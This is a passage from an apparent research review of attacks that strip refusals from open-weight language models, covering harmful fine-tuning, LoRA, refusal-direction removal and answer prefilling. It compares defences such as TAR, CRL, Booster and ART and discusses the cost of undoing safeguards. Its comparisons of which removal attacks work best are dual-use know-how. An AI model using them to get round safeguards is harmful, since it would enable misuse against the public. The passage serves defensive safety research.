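The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, which grades each answer from 0 to 1 for whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. A model that started at 0.45 therefore had to score at least 0.405.

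Every model scored above 0.74 under its most damaging attack, including five with defences that their original developers had released. In 14 of the 21 models, that attack was fine-tuning that combines harmful examples with a known trick for getting round refusals. Its average score was only slightly higher than those of simpler methods, at 0.84 compared with 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and 0.81 for LoRA. A tester with little time would probably learn most of what matters from ordinary fine-tuning with a good search over its settings.

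The limit on lost ability made a large difference in some models. When the researchers dropped it and looked only for the most harmful answers, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's exam accuracy from 59% to 18%. The fine-tuned model would comply with a request for dangerous instructions, but the instructions might well be useless.

Here are three versions of Llama 3 8B. CRL is an extension of circuit breakers.

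| Version | Worst StrongREJECT score | MMLU-Pro before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | 0.18 |

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 but cut the model's exam score by more than half. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Some of the apparent safety may also come from the model's loss of ability, because StrongREJECT gives lower marks to vague or unconvincing answers. The 10% limit doesn't count this damage against TAR, since it is measured from each model's score after the developer has added the defence. A tester should therefore report the loss from the defence separately from the loss from the attack.

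CRL did a little better against accidental changes. After training on harmless data, its average harm score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary version.

In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. LoRA training on 64 harmful examples raised the harm score to 0.86 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and to 0.93 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Both scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families.

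Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harm an attacker could do rather than the least effort an attack would take, and they gave each model one score for all harmful requests, so their results can't show whether some refusals lasted longer than others. But their software already runs the attacks and the search, and limits how much ability the model can lose. Someone could adapt it to measure a resistance ratio by scoring two kinds of request separately and recording the effort each successful attack took.

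### Protection against a weaker attacker

Some defences work against an attacker with fewer options. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. They tuned the settings of two defences against the strongest attack they found within those limits, then searched again for a better attack.

One of the defences, Booster, trains a model so that a simulated step of harmful training has less effect. Tuning Booster cut the harm score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in the base version of Llama 3 8B. A version of TAR reduced the score from 0.39 to 0.22 in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences still had a harm score of at least 0.82.

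The weaker attack isn't realistic for open weights, but a company that sells fine-tuning can impose roughly the same limits. The drop from 0.56 to 0.07 could be very useful to that company, provided it repeats the test on its own model.

Qi and colleagues similarly consider defences that only reduce accidental damage to be real progress, as long as the developer states which threat they are for.

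### Recording the whole attack

A test that checks a model only before and after an attack can't distinguish a defence that failed at step 50 from one that failed at step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, tested 11 models every 100 steps during attacks of 500 steps. They combined the results into one number:

tamper resistance integral = average over the attack of (safety × capability)

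Safety here is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Suppose two models both have a capability of 0.6 throughout, and their safety falls suddenly from 0.7 to 0.3. The product of safety and capability then drops from 0.42 to 0.18. Over 500 steps, the product averages (400 × 0.42 + 100 × 0.18) ÷ 500 = 0.37 for a model whose safety falls after 400 steps, and 0.23 for one whose safety falls after 100.

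TAR came last of the 11 models, whether its score was 0.145, as in the paper's table, or 0.161, as in the text. A model with latent adversarial training scored 0.321. A slightly newer Llama model with no special defence scored 0.316, so latent adversarial training added little or nothing.

TAR's average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model presumably often failed to choose an answer. Multiplying safety by capability keeps such a model from scoring well, but it also lets a capable model with no limit on its knowledge outscore a well-protected one that is slightly less capable.

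The individual measurements are more useful than the combined score for testing a protected tier. They show roughly when each commitment broke, which is needed to calculate the resistance ratio. They also showed that some models recovered temporarily during an attack, so a single check at the end might happen to fall during a recovery.

### Tests that need no training

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether defences against fine-tuning also resist attacks that don't use it. The researchers applied two defences, TAR and SEAM, to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. SEAM is meant to make a model collapse under harmful training. They then edited out the refusal direction, supplied the opening words of the model's answer, or did both.

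Before any attack, the defended models mostly complied with fewer than 10% of harmful requests, though one TAR model complied with 29% on one test set. After being attacked, the models complied with between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, defence and test set.

These rates somewhat favor the attacker because the researchers tried up to 96 versions of the edit on the largest Llama model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. On one test set, this gave 73% for SEAM and 26% for TAR. With a single version chosen in advance, the rates were 58% and 6%, and the TAR model's rate was already 5% before the edit. The lower rates are more relevant to someone who wants one reliable altered model, but someone who wants an answer to one question can try several versions.

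*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found the same weakness in a model whose developers had built in safety during pretraining. The model also gave substantially more harmful answers under attacks on its prompts and activations. The paper recommends testing prompts, activations and weights before release.

Kuo and colleagues propose a remedy called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. At each step, it makes a temporary copy of the model and removes the refusal direction at the layer where removing it does the most damage. It then changes the original weights so that harmful answers become less likely in the edited copy. TAR has the same structure but simulates fine-tuning instead of removing the refusal direction.

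These are the shares of harmful requests that attacks on Llama 3.1 8B got through:

| Defence | After harmful fine-tuning | After removing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART helped against the attack it trained for but not against fine-tuning. The combined defence did fairly well against both, but an attacker will choose whichever attack works better. If a refusal counts as broken once the model complies with more than half of the requests, the combined defence withstands fine-tuning but fails the test because the other attack breaks it.

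ART also raised a small Gemma model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 11%. TAR's 83% in the table is far above the 26% from the researchers' other experiment with the same Llama model and test set. The settings presumably differed, which is another reason not to trust a single figure for a defence.

### A resistance ratio from published figures

Nobody has yet published a resistance ratio for two commitments in one language model, but it is possible to put together a rough one. Casper and colleagues write that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the best post-training safeguards within dozens of steps. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still lacked hazardous biology knowledge after 10,000 steps. Taking 50 steps as the ordinary figure,

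resistance ratio = 10,000 ÷ 50 = 200

The answer changes enormously with the unit:

| Unit | Filtered knowledge | Ordinary safeguard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 10,000 | 50 | 200 |
| Tokens | 305 million | 80,000 | about 3,800 |
| Computing | $100 | $2.50 | 40 |
| Computing and data | $25,000 | $2.50 | 10,000 |

The figure of 80,000 tokens is based on the assumption that each of the 50 steps uses eight examples of 200 tokens. The $2.50 is Volkov's cost for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the $25,000 is a rough guess that includes the cost of finding the data.

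None of these ratios describes a real tier. The figures come from different models, and the filtered ones were about a tenth the size of the model Volkov used. One attack also had to teach a model facts it had never seen, while the other only had to make a model use what it already knew. The ratios therefore reflect the difference between lacking knowledge and refusing to use it more than they reflect how much better a developer can protect one refusal than another.

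The search effort was also unequal. Many people have spent years looking for easy ways to remove refusals, while the figure for filtered knowledge comes from four attacks by the researchers who built the filter. They stopped at 10,000 steps without breaking it, so the true figure for those attacks could be higher, though a better attack could make it much lower.

Casper (2025), who worked on the filtering study, gives a more cautious comparison in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about this research. Casper says that filtering improved resistance about tenfold over earlier post-training defences. Both methods protect the same knowledge, so this is much closer to a like-for-like comparison, but it doesn't compare a protected commitment with an ordinary one, as a test of a tier must.

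A fairer test would start with a model trained on filtered data and give it ordinary refusal training. The same testers, with the same budget, would then try to restore its knowledge of dangerous biology and remove its refusal to write insults. This would still compare knowledge with a refusal, but both would be in the same model. To measure a tier of refusals, the testers would need to harden only the refusal to help with nerve agents and repeat the test on that refusal.

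### Whether raising the cost is worthwhile

Even a high resistance ratio may not stop an attacker. Casper and colleagues doubt that developers can make models resistant enough for this to be a meaningful barrier, since thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are also unsure whether having to find the right data would hold an attacker back.

Attackers used to need skill, because they had to choose the data, set up the training and work out why it failed. AI agents can now do much of this engineering, and the search over settings that Hossain and colleagues ran is already automatic. As attackers need less skill, their remaining costs are mostly computing and data, and computing keeps getting cheaper.

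Suppose the effective cost of computing falls by three-quarters each year. For a safeguard to cost $10,000 to undo three years from now, undoing it today would have to cost 4 × 4 × 4 × $10,000 = $640,000. The cost of training a similar model also limits how much a safeguard can add, because nobody would pay more than that to unlock the original. And an attacker who plans to build a biological weapon has to pay for a laboratory anyway, so an extra $10,000 may not matter much.

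The best counterargument is that most people who might misuse a model are not that determined. Someone who would download an uncensored model out of curiosity may not spend a week and several thousand dollars making one. A delay can also help if governments and companies use the time to prepare other defences. Qi and colleagues add that a durable safeguard would help if someone stole the weights of a private model.

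Sophie's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* sets out measures the US government could take if open models posed an unacceptable biological risk. Sophie thinks the ideal outcome is for safeguards to become robust enough to make these measures unnecessary. People who want open models to stay legal therefore have a political reason to support research on tamper resistance, even if they aren't very worried about misuse.

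Capable AI also helps defenders, since a developer can use the same agents to look for weaknesses before release. But the developer of an open model has to finish this work by the release date, because it can't update the copies people have already downloaded. Attackers in 2029 will be able to use that year's tools on a model downloaded in 2026. A company that keeps its weights private can continue testing and repairing its defence after release.

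Making a safeguard harder to remove won't stop casual attackers if they can download a copy that someone else has altered, or another open model of similar ability that has no safeguard. The added difficulty seems most worthwhile when a model is clearly ahead of the open alternatives and honest users lose little from the defence. They lost very little with O'Brien and colleagues' filter, so even a modest delay could justify it. TAR is much harder to justify because the model lost most of its ability at school maths, and the defence failed when testers ran the same attacks again.
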